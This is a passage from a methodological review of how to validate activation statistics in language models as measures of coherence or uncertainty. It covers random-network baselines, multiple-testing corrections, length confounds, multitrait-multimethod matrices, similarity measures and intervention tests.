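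Neuroscientists have met this problem too. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, then applied a standard test for neurons that represent the value of an action. The test identified 42% of them as action-value neurons, compared with slightly under 10% when the firing rates did not drift. Using an analysis that allowed for drift, they could not confirm any action-value neurons in recordings where earlier work had identified them. A later paper, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, first measured each test's false positives on simulated neurons with realistic autocorrelation. Researchers could take the same precaution with activation statistics.

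A time-shift test preserves the drift in each series and breaks only the alignment between them. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) describes a version in which the researcher correlates the middle part of one series with the matching part of the other, then slides the second series up to $N$ steps in each direction and recalculates the correlation at each step. Let $m$ be the number of alignments, including the true one, that give a correlation at least as high as the true alignment does. The result is significant at level $\alpha$ if $m \le \alpha(N+1)$. With $N = 19$ and the 5% level, the true alignment must give a higher correlation than all 38 others. In simulations, this happened for 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and 869 of 1,000 related pairs. A standard test usually found a relationship even in the unrelated pairs.

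Harris's proof requires at least one series to be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour stays the same throughout. Norms and attention entropy often aren't stationary, because they change with position. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) uses shifts that wrap around, joining the end of a series to its beginning. In a language model, this could put the first token's enormous norm right after the last token's ordinary one.

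A safer baseline for language models pairs the norms from one text with the uncertainty from another text of the same length, which keeps every value at its original position. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses a related method, comparing recordings with artificial "pseudo-sessions" to avoid "nonsense correlations". Permuting the labels is enough when each run contributes a single number and the runs are independent.

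### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge what emotion each person was feeling. Their paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that a scanner divides the volume into. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

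We would expect about eight significant voxels by chance alone. Noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so false positives tend to form clusters that resemble active brain regions. The team had required at least three adjacent voxels, a common safeguard at the time, but the cluster still met this requirement. In their later article, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 relevant studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not applied a proper correction.

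*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model from 2018. The researchers gave the model entirely random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the token vectors in each sentence, reduced the averages at each layer to a set of principal components, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they did not expect these weak correlations to survive a correction. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance, and multiple testing would not explain that result.

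The paper separates four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail. Each has a counterpart among activation statistics:

- Estimation error means that the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or that the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. A rule that higher cosines mean more coherence fails in this way if errors accompany both very low and very high values.
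- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. Contradiction and repetition were both possible explanations of matrix entropy's perfect score in the study by Yeats and colleagues.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations and concludes that the network computes sentiment.

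The random BERT combines the first and last of these. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem, but random networks do little to solve it. Testing a method on a network with random weights can show that the method finds things that aren't there, but it can't show which of two explanations correctly describes what a trained network does.

### Testing against random networks

To turn the demonstration into a test, the team compared the result from the trained network, $T_{\text{obs}}$, with results from $B$ copies that had random weights:

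$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{null}}^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The paper's claim that no dead-salmon results can remain after this test is too strong, because a random network can still pass up to one time in twenty at the 5% level.

The team used 100 random networks in each of three experiments. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M, and the trained model clearly did better than the random ones by the final layers.

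Most of BERT's layers may still contain information about grammar despite these results. A word's starting vector already contains a lot of information about its part of speech, and much of that survives a pass through random layers. Similarly, Pythia's starting vectors explained about 45% of the variation in the location of places, and random layers reduced this only to 38%. The right comparison for a trained layer's score is therefore the score of a random layer with the same input.

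*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for single dimensions of the residual stream that respond to recognisable features. In untrained copies of three current models, the average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.68, which the paper attributes to similarities between the input vectors. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, so comparing them with the chance level of 0.5 would have overstated the effect of training. However, the paper used only one random seed, and by the formula above, a single random network can't give a p-value below 0.5.

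Some nulls from the salmon paper that need less compute do not work for the statistics in this report. One is a random rotation of the residual stream at the layer under study. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it leaves norms, cosines and matrix entropy at that layer unchanged. Every null value therefore equals the observed one, and the p-value is always 1.

### What passing the random-network test shows

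A statistic can pass the test without measuring coherence, because passing shows only that training affects the statistic. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which combines attention across layers to estimate how much each input contributes, shows how easy it can be to pass. At every depth tested, the resulting profiles differed between trained and random transformers, and the random ones stayed close to uniform. Training also produces attention sinks, induction heads and massive activations, all of which change attention entropy, head similarity and norms whether or not the text is coherent. The same caution applies to a random-network check on synergy, a measure of integration that a later section examines.

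Partly trained checkpoints make a harder comparison. A checkpoint that writes grammatical sentences but can't yet keep a story consistent may already have attention sinks and induction heads. If head similarity is the same in that checkpoint as in the finished model, it probably doesn't measure consistency. A rise in similarity at the point in training when consistency improves would be better evidence for the claim. But models acquire many abilities together, so the researcher should also check that similarity doesn't track other abilities, such as vocabulary or arithmetic, equally well.

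Any difference between checkpoints also has to be larger than the difference between two training runs that vary only in their random seed. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used repeated runs of light reinforcement learning as this kind of baseline for seven statistics describing how often and how strongly a model's internal features are active. For all seven, the change from the original model to the trained one was within the range of differences between runs. When the researchers recomputed the results with four runs, the change stayed within that range in all four runs for four of the statistics, but in only two runs for the measures of activation strength. This doesn't mean activation statistics can be ignored, because heavier training did change them in another model, and a researcher with only one run of each kind could not have told the two cases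 apart.

### Four hundred and eighty tests

A researcher who tests six statistics at each of Llama 3.1 70B's 80 layers runs 480 tests. If none of the statistics is related to coherence, an average of 480 × 0.05 = 24 tests will still be significant at the 5% level. Testing one statistic on each of the 64 heads in every layer takes 5,120 tests, with 256 expected false positives.

These false positives tend to cluster. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so if one passes by chance, the next probably will too. A study might therefore find nothing, or it might find an effect across 20 consecutive middle layers that looks like an anatomical discovery. The salmon's cluster of voxels looked convincing for the same reason.

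The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 480 results then needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, however the tests are related. But it is stricter than necessary when the tests are highly correlated, as Bennett and colleagues point out for neighbouring voxels.

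The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/480$. The first $k$ results count as significant. If 48 results qualify, for example, the largest p-value among them is at most 0.005. This procedure suits a search for layers worth studying further, where a few false positives are tolerable.

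A third method accounts for the correlations directly. After each random reassignment of the labels, the researcher recomputes all 480 results on a common scale and keeps only the largest. A result from the real labels is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maximums. The same approach can be used with random networks, where 19 networks are enough if each contributes only its largest result, while Bonferroni would require at least 9,599 to reach a p-value low enough for 480 tests.

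Reporting only the best layer exaggerates the size of an effect as well as its significance. With 100 coherent and 100 incoherent texts, a useless statistic has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04. If the 80 layers were independent, the best of them would average about 0.60, and choosing the best of all 480 results would raise this to 0.62. Correlation between layers reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Bennett and colleagues describe the same mistake in brain imaging, where researchers select voxels for their high correlation and then report that correlation. The AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.57 that Yeats and colleagues found for wrong numbers across subjects were also the best of 32 layers, so they may be no better than chance.

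Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of texts and reporting the result on another, keeping all answers to a given prompt in the same set. They can also fix the layer in advance. Either way, plotting the result for every layer lets readers see whether the reported one is typical.

### Can length do the detector's job?

A statistic may beat chance, random networks and a proper correction, and still do no better than counting tokens. *The Illusion of Progress* found that effective rank barely outperformed answer length at detecting wrong answers, and it also compares other detectors with answer length. Eigenscore, for example, uses hidden states to measure how much several sampled answers to a question differ. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 for Mistral 7B. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three question sets, with example answers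 in the prompt.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own answer) | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy (how much sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Eigenscore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Variation in length between sampled answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Average length of sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |

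For Llama, variation in length did as well as Eigenscore, and for Mistral, average length did slightly better. Anyone who proposes Eigenscore as a measure of the model's internal consistency therefore has to show what it detects beyond length. Semantic entropy beat every length measure in both models, and perplexity did in Llama, so the table doesn't show that detectors in general only measure length.

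In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty measures with a plain token count on four tasks and three models. Token count was the best detector of hallucinations in one of the twelve combinations, where Llama 2 13B answered from supplied documents, with an AUROC of 0.75. The share of responses with unsupported statements rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

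The definition of an error may account for much of this increase. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one unsupported passage, so a longer response had more chances to contain one. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of being unsupported, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would count as hallucinated. Length would then be a good detector even if it carried no information about the model's uncertainty.

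Agnimo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each fifth, among responses of similar length, and found that whether length explained the results depended on the measure and the model. Token count's score fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, as expected when length hardly varies. Two measures based on token probabilities still scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in every fifth for Mistral 7B, so length can't explain their success there. They scored near or below chance for both Llama models. An attention-based score did better on longer responses from Llama 2 13B, rising from 0.50 to 0.77, but showed no such trend for Mistral.

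In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) computed a confidence score before the model had written its answer. The score measures how concentrated the probabilities are among the 100 most likely candidates for the answer's first meaningful word. Across two sets of factual questions and three models, it correlated with answer length at between −0.11 and −0.25. Wrong answers tend to be longer and less confident, which could produce such a correlation without any direct link between confidence and length. When Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness, the correlation shrank to between −0.02 and −0.05 in four of the six combinations of question set and model, and was about −0.17 in the other two. The study shows that the score isn't just a measure of length, but not how much better it is at detecting errors, because they did not report how well length alone would have detected them.

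### What hidden states add to the output

Besides length, other features that can be observed without access to a model's activations may reveal errors, including the wording of the answer, the probabilities of its tokens and the agreement between repeated answers. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined these with length into one strong baseline and measured how much hidden states improved it.

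Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did two computer security tasks, one testing recall and the other using multiple-choice questions. In the recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to supply its official identifier. An answer was wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist in the catalogue.

For each task, the team trained five simple classifiers to predict errors. One used the answer itself (the identifier or the chosen letter), and the others used surface features such as length, the answer's text, the token probabilities and agreement between samples, and the prompt. A further classifier combined the five scores into a baseline, $S^*$. The team then trained a sixth classifier on the hidden states, $H$, at a layer 70% of the way through the network, and added its score to the combination. The conditional gain is

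$$\Delta_H = \mathrm{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \mathrm{AUROC}(S^*).$$

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.0596 |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but Qwen's hidden states added 0.0016, far less than someone who saw only their 0.944 might have expected.

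The abstract reports gains of about 0.004 and 0.039, but the analysis that the team fixed in advance, which used Qwen, found 0.0016 and 0.0289. The 0.004 matches either Llama's recall result or a later Qwen variant that gained 0.0043. The 0.039 comes from a further multiple-choice comparison for Llama, where adding the full response text to the baseline reduced the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. The paper labels all three of these results non-confirmatory. The abstract omits the 0.0596, so it does not simply report the largest gains, but the planned Qwen figures are the better choice for the main result.

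The recall baseline was strong because the identifier alone predicted errors in Qwen's answers with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.929 for the full text. An identifier either exists or doesn't, so the label depends almost entirely on the string. The team kept answers to the same prompt together when they split the data, but the same identifier could appear in both the training and test sets. Qwen's answers contained only 870 distinct identifiers, repeated about a dozen times on average, so a classifier could memorize which ones were fake. The hidden states came from the identifier's own tokens and may have allowed the same shortcut. Li, Ma and Wang acknowledge that their data can't show how well any of these methods would work on unseen identifiers.

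A baseline of 0.989 also leaves little room for improvement. The gain of 0.0016 is 14% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and Qwen's multiple-choice gain of 0.0289 is 16% of the corresponding gap. By this rough measure, hidden states were about equally useful in both tasks.

The strength of the baseline matters even more. When the team removed token probabilities and between-sample agreement from Qwen's multiple-choice comparison, the baseline fell to 0.568 and the gain rose to 0.257, almost nine times the original gain. But the combined detector fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A paper that compared hidden states only with a weak baseline could report a very large gain for an inferior detector. The method of reading the hidden states also matters, since replacing the simple classifier with a small neural network reduced the original gain to 0.0045, which was not distinguishable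 from zero.

Li, Yu and colleagues ran a similar check on their gratitude score. Researchers can do the same for a single activation statistic, using a baseline that includes repetition and token probabilities as well as length and topic. If adding the statistic improves on the baseline for new texts, the added information may still not concern coherence. Researchers have good reason not to use the statistic as a detector if it adds nothing, but it could still measure coherence, just as a second accurate thermometer measures temperature without adding to what the first one shows.

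## Checking agreement with other measures

If head similarity measures freedom from contradiction, it should correlate with other measures of contradiction, such as the number of contradictions careful readers find. Psychologists call this convergent evidence. Head similarity should also correlate only weakly with measures of unrelated properties, such as how often a text mentions its author, which is called discriminant evidence. A researcher needs both, because a statistic that mostly reflects length will correlate somewhat with any other measure that length affects.

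### Reliability and shrinking correlations

A statistic can't agree closely with another measure if its own values are inconsistent across repeated measurements. To check consistency, a researcher could compute head similarity for 200 responses and for a paraphrase of each, then correlate the two sets of values. Other sources of error need separate checks, such as rewording the prompts or using models that differ only in their training seed, because high agreement across paraphrases is no evidence of agreement across seeds.

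Rounding a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits, which people often do to save memory, can also affect these statistics. The log determinant is especially sensitive because a token nearly identical to an earlier one has a tiny squared distance from the space spanned by earlier tokens. If rounding raises that squared distance from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the token's contribution to the log determinant changes from −9.2 to −8.5, while matrix entropy hardly changes.

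Unreliability makes correlations look smaller than they are, an effect called attenuation. If two properties have a true correlation $r_{\text{true}}$ and the measures have reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, the expected correlation between the measures is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}.$$

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.50 between them appears as 0.32. Averaging the first measure over four paraphrases would raise its reliability to about 0.86, if the paraphrases' errors are independent, and the observed correlation to 0.39. Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, but errors in the reliabilities carry over to the estimate. If they underestimated the reliabilities as 0.4 and 0.5, they would correct 0.32 to 0.72 instead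 of 0.50. A paper should therefore report both the observed and corrected correlations.

A statistic can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. A paraphrase is usually about as long as the original, so a statistic that measures only length will be very reliable across paraphrases. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used acoustic measurements of vowels as a standard for judging speech models. They found that measurements from two halves of the recordings agreed almost perfectly, with a median reliability of 0.997, but point out that a consistent error in the measurement software would appear in both halves and leave this figure unchanged.

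### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two measures may agree because they work in the same way. For instance, two questionnaires may both pick up a tendency to answer "yes". *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to detect this. The researcher measures at least two properties ("traits"), each by at least two methods, and tabulates all the correlations.

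In an invented example, a researcher wants to measure coherence and self-reference in 300 responses from a language model. The researcher chooses an activation statistic for each property, such as head similarity for coherence and the autocorrelation of norms for self-reference. Each property also has a behavioural test based on what the model wrote. Readers score each response for freedom from contradiction to test coherence, and record the share of its sentences that are about the model itself to test self-reference.

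| Failing matrix (invented) | Coherence statistic | Self-reference statistic | Coherence test | Self-reference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence statistic | (0.85) | | | |
| Self-reference statistic | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Coherence test | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.75) | |
| Self-reference test | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.70) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. They replace each measure's correlation with itself, which would always be 1 (*Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, Lancaster University glossary). They are all reasonably high here, so noise is not the main problem.

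For each property, the two measures correlate at 0.25, which is less than the 0.60 correlation between the two activation statistics, even though those are supposed to measure different properties. The coherence statistic also correlates almost as strongly with the test of self-reference (0.22) as with the test of coherence (0.25). With 300 responses, a correlation of 0.25 is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.0001), so a researcher who reported only the correlations between measures of the same property could present them as convergent evidence.

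The most likely explanation is that both statistics are affected by something else, such as length. If length correlated at 0.77 with each statistic, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.59 between them. Correcting for unreliability doesn't help, because it raises both correlations, the 0.25 for coherence to 0.31 and the 0.60 to 0.73.

| Passing matrix (invented) | Coherence statistic | Self-reference statistic | Coherence test | Self-reference test |
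|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence statistic | (0.85) | | | |
| Self-reference statistic | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Coherence test | 0.55 | 0.10 | (0.75) | |
| Self-reference test | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.15 | (0.70) |

In this matrix, measures of the same property correlate at 0.55 and 0.50, well above every correlation between different properties. Those correlations don't have to be zero, because the properties may be related. With three or more properties, Campbell and Fiske also look for the same pattern of relationships between properties across methods.

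A matrix can show the expected correlations for the wrong reason. Longer responses have more room for contradictions, so if head similarity also falls with length, the 0.55 correlation may come from length alone. The rest of the matrix wouldn't reveal this, because the self-reference test uses a share of sentences, which length needn't affect. The researcher should recompute the correlations among responses of similar length and repetition.

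Coherence and self-reference are also easy to tell apart. A harder test would add a property that people might confuse with coherence, such as fluency or confidence. If the coherence statistic correlates at 0.55 with readers' scores for contradiction and 0.60 with their scores for fluency, it is probably the wrong statistic for measuring contradiction.

Sample size matters more here than for a single correlation, because the method compares correlations with each other. With 300 responses, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.50 is 0.41 to 0.58. With 50 responses it is 0.26 to 0.68, which is too wide to distinguish most passing matrices from failing ones. Marsh et al. extend Campbell and Fiske's method with latent correlations, which estimate how the properties would correlate without measurement error.

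### Six measures of integrated information

Measures with the same name and similar motivations can still disagree. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures of how far a system's parts work together. Five descend from a measure in integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, and the sixth, causal density, has a separate origin. The simplest, "whole-minus-sum" Φ, takes the information that the whole system's past gives about its present and subtracts what each part's past gives about its own present:

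$$\Phi = I(X_{\text{past}};X_{\text{now}}) - \sum_k I(M^k_{\text{past}};M^k_{\text{now}}).$$

Here $X$ is the whole system, $M^k$ is its $k$-th part and $I$ is mutual information, measured in bits. If two parts always hold the same random bit and never change it, the whole carries 1 bit forward and so does each part. Φ is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is hard to interpret as an amount of integration.

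The team simulated small networks in which each node's next value is a weighted sum of the current values plus random noise. They varied the strength of the connections, the layout of the network and how much of the noise the nodes shared. Shared noise makes the nodes' values rise and fall together even when the nodes don't affect each other, so a good measure of integration shouldn't count it as interaction. The table shows the results for a two-node network as the shared noise increased.

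| Measure | What it quantifies | Effect of more shared noise |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Information lost by splitting the system | Falls and becomes negative |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting it | Rises without limit |
| Integrated synergy | Predictive information available only from the parts together | Falls to zero |
| Decoder-based Φ | Accuracy lost in decoding the past | Falls to zero |
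| Geometric Φ | Distance from a system with the links between parts cut | None |
| Causal density | Average flow of information between pairs of parts | Falls to zero |

Three of the measures behave alike in this table, but not in larger networks. In an eight-node network, integrated synergy rose slightly as shared noise increased, while decoder-based Φ and causal density still fell. Across all the analyses, no two of the six measures agreed consistently.

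Some of the comparisons would have been misleading on their own, because they looked like strong convergent evidence. When the team ranked six eight-node networks, geometric Φ and integrated synergy produced exactly the same order, despite responding differently to noise. But a simple control, the total information that the past gives about the present, also produced that order without splitting the system into parts, so the agreement was no evidence that either measure captured integration in particular. The one-way ring, which both measures ranked first, also came last on an index of network structure.

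*Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019) later explained the disagreement. It splits the information that passes from a two-part system's past to its future into 16 components, according to where the information starts and where it ends: in the first part only, in the second part only, in both parts separately, or only in the two together. Each measure adds up a different selection of these components.

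Three toy systems make the point. Each has two parts that can be 0 or 1, with random starting values:

- In the copy system, the second part takes the first part's old value, and the first part becomes random.
- In the comparison system, the first part becomes 1 if the two old values differed and 0 if they matched. The second part becomes random.
- In the parity system, both new values are random, except that they match if the old values matched and differ if the old values differed.

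| System | Whole-minus-sum Φ | Causal density | Integrated synergy | Geometric Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Positive | Positive | Zero | Positive |
| Comparison | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Parity | Positive | Zero | Positive | Zero |

Whole-minus-sum Φ is 1 bit in all three systems, although they do different things. Causal density and integrated synergy give opposite results for the copy and parity systems. A researcher who studied only systems like the comparison system would see all four measures agree and might conclude that they were interchangeable. The same could happen with activation statistics compared on only one kind of text. Because the measures can disagree, anyone who claims that a language model is "integrated" has to say which of these effects they mean.

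### Similarity between networks

Machine learning has a closer parallel in measures of how similar two networks, or two layers, are in the way they represent the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes more than 50 such measures and notes that different ones can give materially different results for the same pair of models. One of the most popular is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, the researcher subtracts the average vector and computes the table of inner products between every pair of inputs. In its usual linear form, CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

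$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\,G'_{ij}}{\|G\|\,\|G'\|}.$$

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, tested how closely CKA is tied to what a network does. They retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. They could make the table of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree or a sword, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. They also showed that moving one input's vector out of tens of thousands can bring CKA close to zero if the vector moves far enough. Massive activations could have a similar effect if only one of the two layers has them.

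Deliberate manipulation shows that CKA and behaviour can diverge, but not how often they do in ordinary networks. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together and say they don't mean to discredit CKA. *ReSi*, a benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), gives a better idea of how measures perform on ordinary networks. It compares 24 measures on six tests, such as whether networks with similar representations also give similar answers. No measure consistently did best. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

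A measure can rank first in a comparison and still agree only modestly with behaviour. In one set of tests, on versions of BERT that classify film reviews, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with similarity in the models' output probabilities and −0.06 with similarity in their accuracy. The second figure counts against CKA less than it may seem to, because two models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. The difference between the two figures shows how much a measure's apparent performance depends on which behaviour the researcher chooses.

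Using several measures doesn't help if they share a confound. Earlier work had found that networks represent inputs more similarly as they grow, even when some process images and others text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many similarity measures rise with a network's width, the number of dimensions in its vectors, even when the representations are unrelated. For vectors of independent random numbers, the expected value of CKA, a similarity measure, is about $d/(n+d)$, with $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.80. Real representations vary in fewer directions, so the effect is usually smaller.

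Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score of the best pair. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which inputs were paired and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best pair. Most of the convergence then disappeared from measures that use all the distances between inputs, but it remained in measures that use only which inputs are nearest neighbours. For ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, chance agreement is about 1% at any width. Several of the measures that use all the distances had shown convergence largely because width and depth inflated them all, much as length could inflate both statistics in the failing matrix.

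Agreement also depends on which cases the researcher includes. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked 27 representations of speech by how well they matched the acoustic layout of vowels, using CKA and two other measures. Across all 27, the correlations between each pair of rankings were between 0.94 and 0.97. When they left out the controls, mostly untrained networks, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. For English alone, one correlation was only 0.64. Almost any measure can distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, so including both makes measures look more interchangeable than they are. Similarly, an activation statistic can appear to match readers' judgments of coherence if half of the texts are random words.

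### When no accepted measure exists

Comparing measures can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. Khaous and Wisniewski could go further because phoneticians can measure the layout of vowels from sound recordings, without using the models under test. Nobody has an independent measure like this for the coherence of a model's internal state, and one would be even harder to find for other properties.

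One substitute is to build cases in which the answer is known. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of networks differently, for example on correct or random labels, and checked whether each measure found more similarity within groups than between them. They acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns, so networks in the same group may still differ internally. Mediano, Seth and Barrett relied on theory instead, expecting a good measure to rise with the strength of connections and fall with shared noise. To test a measure of contradiction, a researcher can write texts with and without one. Self-reference in a text is just as easy to test, but a model's representation of itself is much harder, because nobody knows how to build a model that certainly has one and a matching model that certainly doesn't.

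Behaviour is the usual alternative, but whether it should be the standard depends on the claim. If a statistic is claimed to detect contradictions in text, careful readers' judgments come close to defining what counts as a contradiction, so a statistic that disagrees with them is probably wrong unless the readers made a mistake. If the claim is about an internal state, behaviour is only one of the state's possible effects. A model could have the state without showing it, or learn to produce the expected behaviour without having the state.

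Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, show how a behavioural test can look sound but fail further checks. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro three tasks, each in five wordings, on describing itself consistently, repairing contradictions and judging its own continuity. It scored 0.80 out of 1, after a penalty for variation between wordings. Telling it to play a fully conscious being changed the score by only 0.01. They then changed the conditions in four other ways, such as shortening the context or suggesting that the model had more or less of an inner life, and none of their predictions held. The results met their criterion for a reversal in three of the four cases, including the one with the suggestions.

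The trial was small, and GPT-5.2 Pro graded its own answers. Still, an activation statistic that correlated with the 0.80 score would have agreed with a measure that changes under conditions that shouldn't affect it. Hughes and Nguyen declined to estimate the probability of consciousness from these results, partly because they had not yet measured how much the model's style influences human judges.

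A better approach is to treat the statistic and the behavioural tests as imperfect measures and use several tests that are likely to fail in different ways. For coherence, one test might use readers' counts of contradictions, and another might ask the model the same question at several points and check whether its answers agree. Suppose the statistic correlates at 0.40 with the first test and 0.30 with the second, and the tests correlate at 0.60 with each other. If the three measures have only one thing in common, the share of the statistic's variance due to it is

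$$\frac{0.40\times0.30}{0.60} = 0.20.$$

By the same calculation, the first test gets 80% of its variance from the common factor and the second gets 45%. The calculation doesn't assume that any of the three measures is correct, but it does assume that their errors are independent. It also doesn't identify the common factor. If length affects all three measures, the factor may be length, so the researcher has to match lengths first.

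Where the statistic and the tests still disagree, the individual cases are worth reading. Suppose the statistic is low for 20 responses that readers called consistent. If a second group of readers checks them more closely and finds contradictions in 15, the first readers were the weaker measure. The second group shouldn't know the statistic's values, and they should also check a similar number of responses on which the two measures agreed. Otherwise, their closer reading may find contradictions that the first readers would have missed in any set of responses.

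## Intervening on the model to test the reading

A statistic can agree with every behavioural test of coherence and still respond only to something that accompanies coherence. Researchers can learn more through two kinds of intervention, which are easy to confuse. In a response test, the researcher changes coherence by an independent route, such as rewriting the text, and checks whether the statistic changes with it. In an effect test, the researcher edits the activations from which the statistic is computed and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

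A thermometer passes the response test because heating a room raises its reading. It fails the effect test because warming the bulb with a finger raises the reading without heating the room, but it is still a good thermometer. On the causal account of validity, the response test provides more direct evidence. The effect test shows whether the activity helps to produce behaviour, which matters for a claim such as "the model hedges because its attention is scattered".

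### A design for each test

Suppose someone claims that attention entropy measures how uncertain a model is about which earlier passage answers a question. A response test could use four versions of a short text.

| Text | Question | Is the answer clear? | Predicted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hall used the red box. Ben Shaw used the blue box. | Which box did Ben use? | Yes | Reference |
| Ben Hall used the red box. Ben Shaw used the blue box. | Which box did Ben use? | No | Higher |
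| Tom Hall used the red box. Ben Shaw used the blue box. | Which box did he use? | No | Higher |
| Tom Shaw used the red box. Ben Shaw used the blue box. | Which box did Ben use? | Yes | Unchanged |

Each version differs from the reference by one word, so length and position stay the same if every name is a single token. The second version repeats a name, which alone could raise entropy because some heads attend to matching words. The third version therefore creates doubt with no repeated name, and the fourth repeats a name but leaves the answer clear. The researcher first confirms that the model is uncertain by checking that it divides its probability between "red" and "blue", then compares entropy at the last token with the sinks removed. The result counts against the claim if entropy rises as much in the fourth version as in the second, or doesn't rise in the third.

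An effect test needs only the reference text. The researcher flattens the attention of the same heads and checks whether the model starts to divide its answer between the two colours. Halving a head's scores before the softmax turns weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 into about 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, which raises the entropy from 0.94 to 1.27 without changing how the tokens rank by weight. The rise in entropy should be about as large as the one in the response test. If the answers change, the spread of these heads' attention affects them. This wouldn't show that entropy measures uncertainty, because the flattened heads may have failed to retrieve the colour.

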